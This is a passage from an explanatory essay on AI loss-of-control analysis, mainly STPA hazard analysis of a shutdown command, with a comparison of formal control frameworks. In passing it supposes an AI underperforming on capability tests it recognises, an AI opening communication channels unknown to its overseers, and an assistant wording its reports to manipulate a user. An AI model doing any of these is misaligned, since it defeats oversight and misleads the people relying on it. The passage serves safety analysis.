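4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command, or turn it into a loss.

One command he examines is a shutdown, which lets a developer team switch off an AI system that may be leaking confidential data. The third stage tests this command in four ways.

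| Test | How the shutdown becomes unsafe |
|---|---|
| The team doesn't give the command | The system leaks data and keeps running |
| The team gives it when it shouldn't | The system goes down although nothing has leaked |
| The timing or order is wrong | The team delays after an attempted leak |
| The duration is wrong | The system stays off long after the team has investigated and fixed the problem |

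In all of these rows, the problem lies with the people giving the command, so an analysis of only whether the AI will obey an off switch would miss it. At the fourth stage, an analyst might find that the team delays because alerts arrive once a day, or because two managers each believe the other has to approve a shutdown. Faster alerts would solve only the first problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) stresses that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop works properly. In this example, the alarm, the switch and each manager's knowledge of the rules could all pass separate tests.

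Other versions check each command for more kinds of problems. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) considers whether a command is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early, and reports that language models were effective at working through this checklist. Such help matters because the number of cases to examine grows quickly. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 5 components and 20 commands could yield 80 unsafe commands and 320 loss scenarios.

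The method produces requirements, which can be harder to meet than to write. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the hazard that an AI's capabilities outgrow its safeguards. It requires that the safeguards always match or exceed the capabilities, and that the system detect any shortfall and respond by strengthening the safeguards or restricting the AI. Both requirements are sensible, but they depend on measuring what the AI can do, and those measurements would be too low if the AI recognised tests and underperformed on them.

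STPA has a practical record outside AI. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He concludes that in frontier AI, too, the method can reveal causes that unstructured brainstorming might miss. STPA cannot show that analysts have found every cause, because they draw the control structure from what they know. If an AI opens a channel without their knowledge, the diagram will not include it.

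### Predictions, guarantees and descriptions

These frameworks differ in how much they can establish, and each still leaves an important choice to the analyst.

| Framework | Predictions | Guarantees | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural systems | Which trajectories can occur | Connecting systems adds no new ones | The variables and their laws |
| Cartesian frames | None about what the agent will do | What the agent can force, whatever the environment does | The possible worlds and each side's options |
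| Causal test for agents | Whether a system will adapt when its effects change | The right agents and goals, under five assumptions | The variables |
| Chin and colleagues' account | None in numbers | None | Whose control, over which goals, and how reliable |
| STPA | Possible ways to fail, without probabilities | None | The losses and the control structure |

None of these frameworks fixes the controller in advance, but each requires someone to decide which parts of the world to include (last column). That choice limits the usefulness of everything in the other columns, because a theorem can be true and still be useless if its variables are badly chosen.

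Evidence can correct some of these choices more easily than others. A transcript outside the permitted set refutes a behavioural model. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a system is not an agent if it ignores a change in the effects of its actions after a fair chance to learn of it. It is harder to say what observation would refute Chin and colleagues' account, which works mainly as a checklist. But a checklist can prevent more accidents than a theorem whose assumptions nobody can satisfy, and STPA is the only one of the five with a reported case of finding faults in a large working system.

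The methods can also correct one another. An STPA diagram of Nadia's finances would show her instructions going to the assistant and its reports coming back as feedback. An intervention test could then establish whether the assistant words those reports to influence what she does next. If so, the reports are also control inputs, and the diagram should have a control arrow from the assistant to Nadia.
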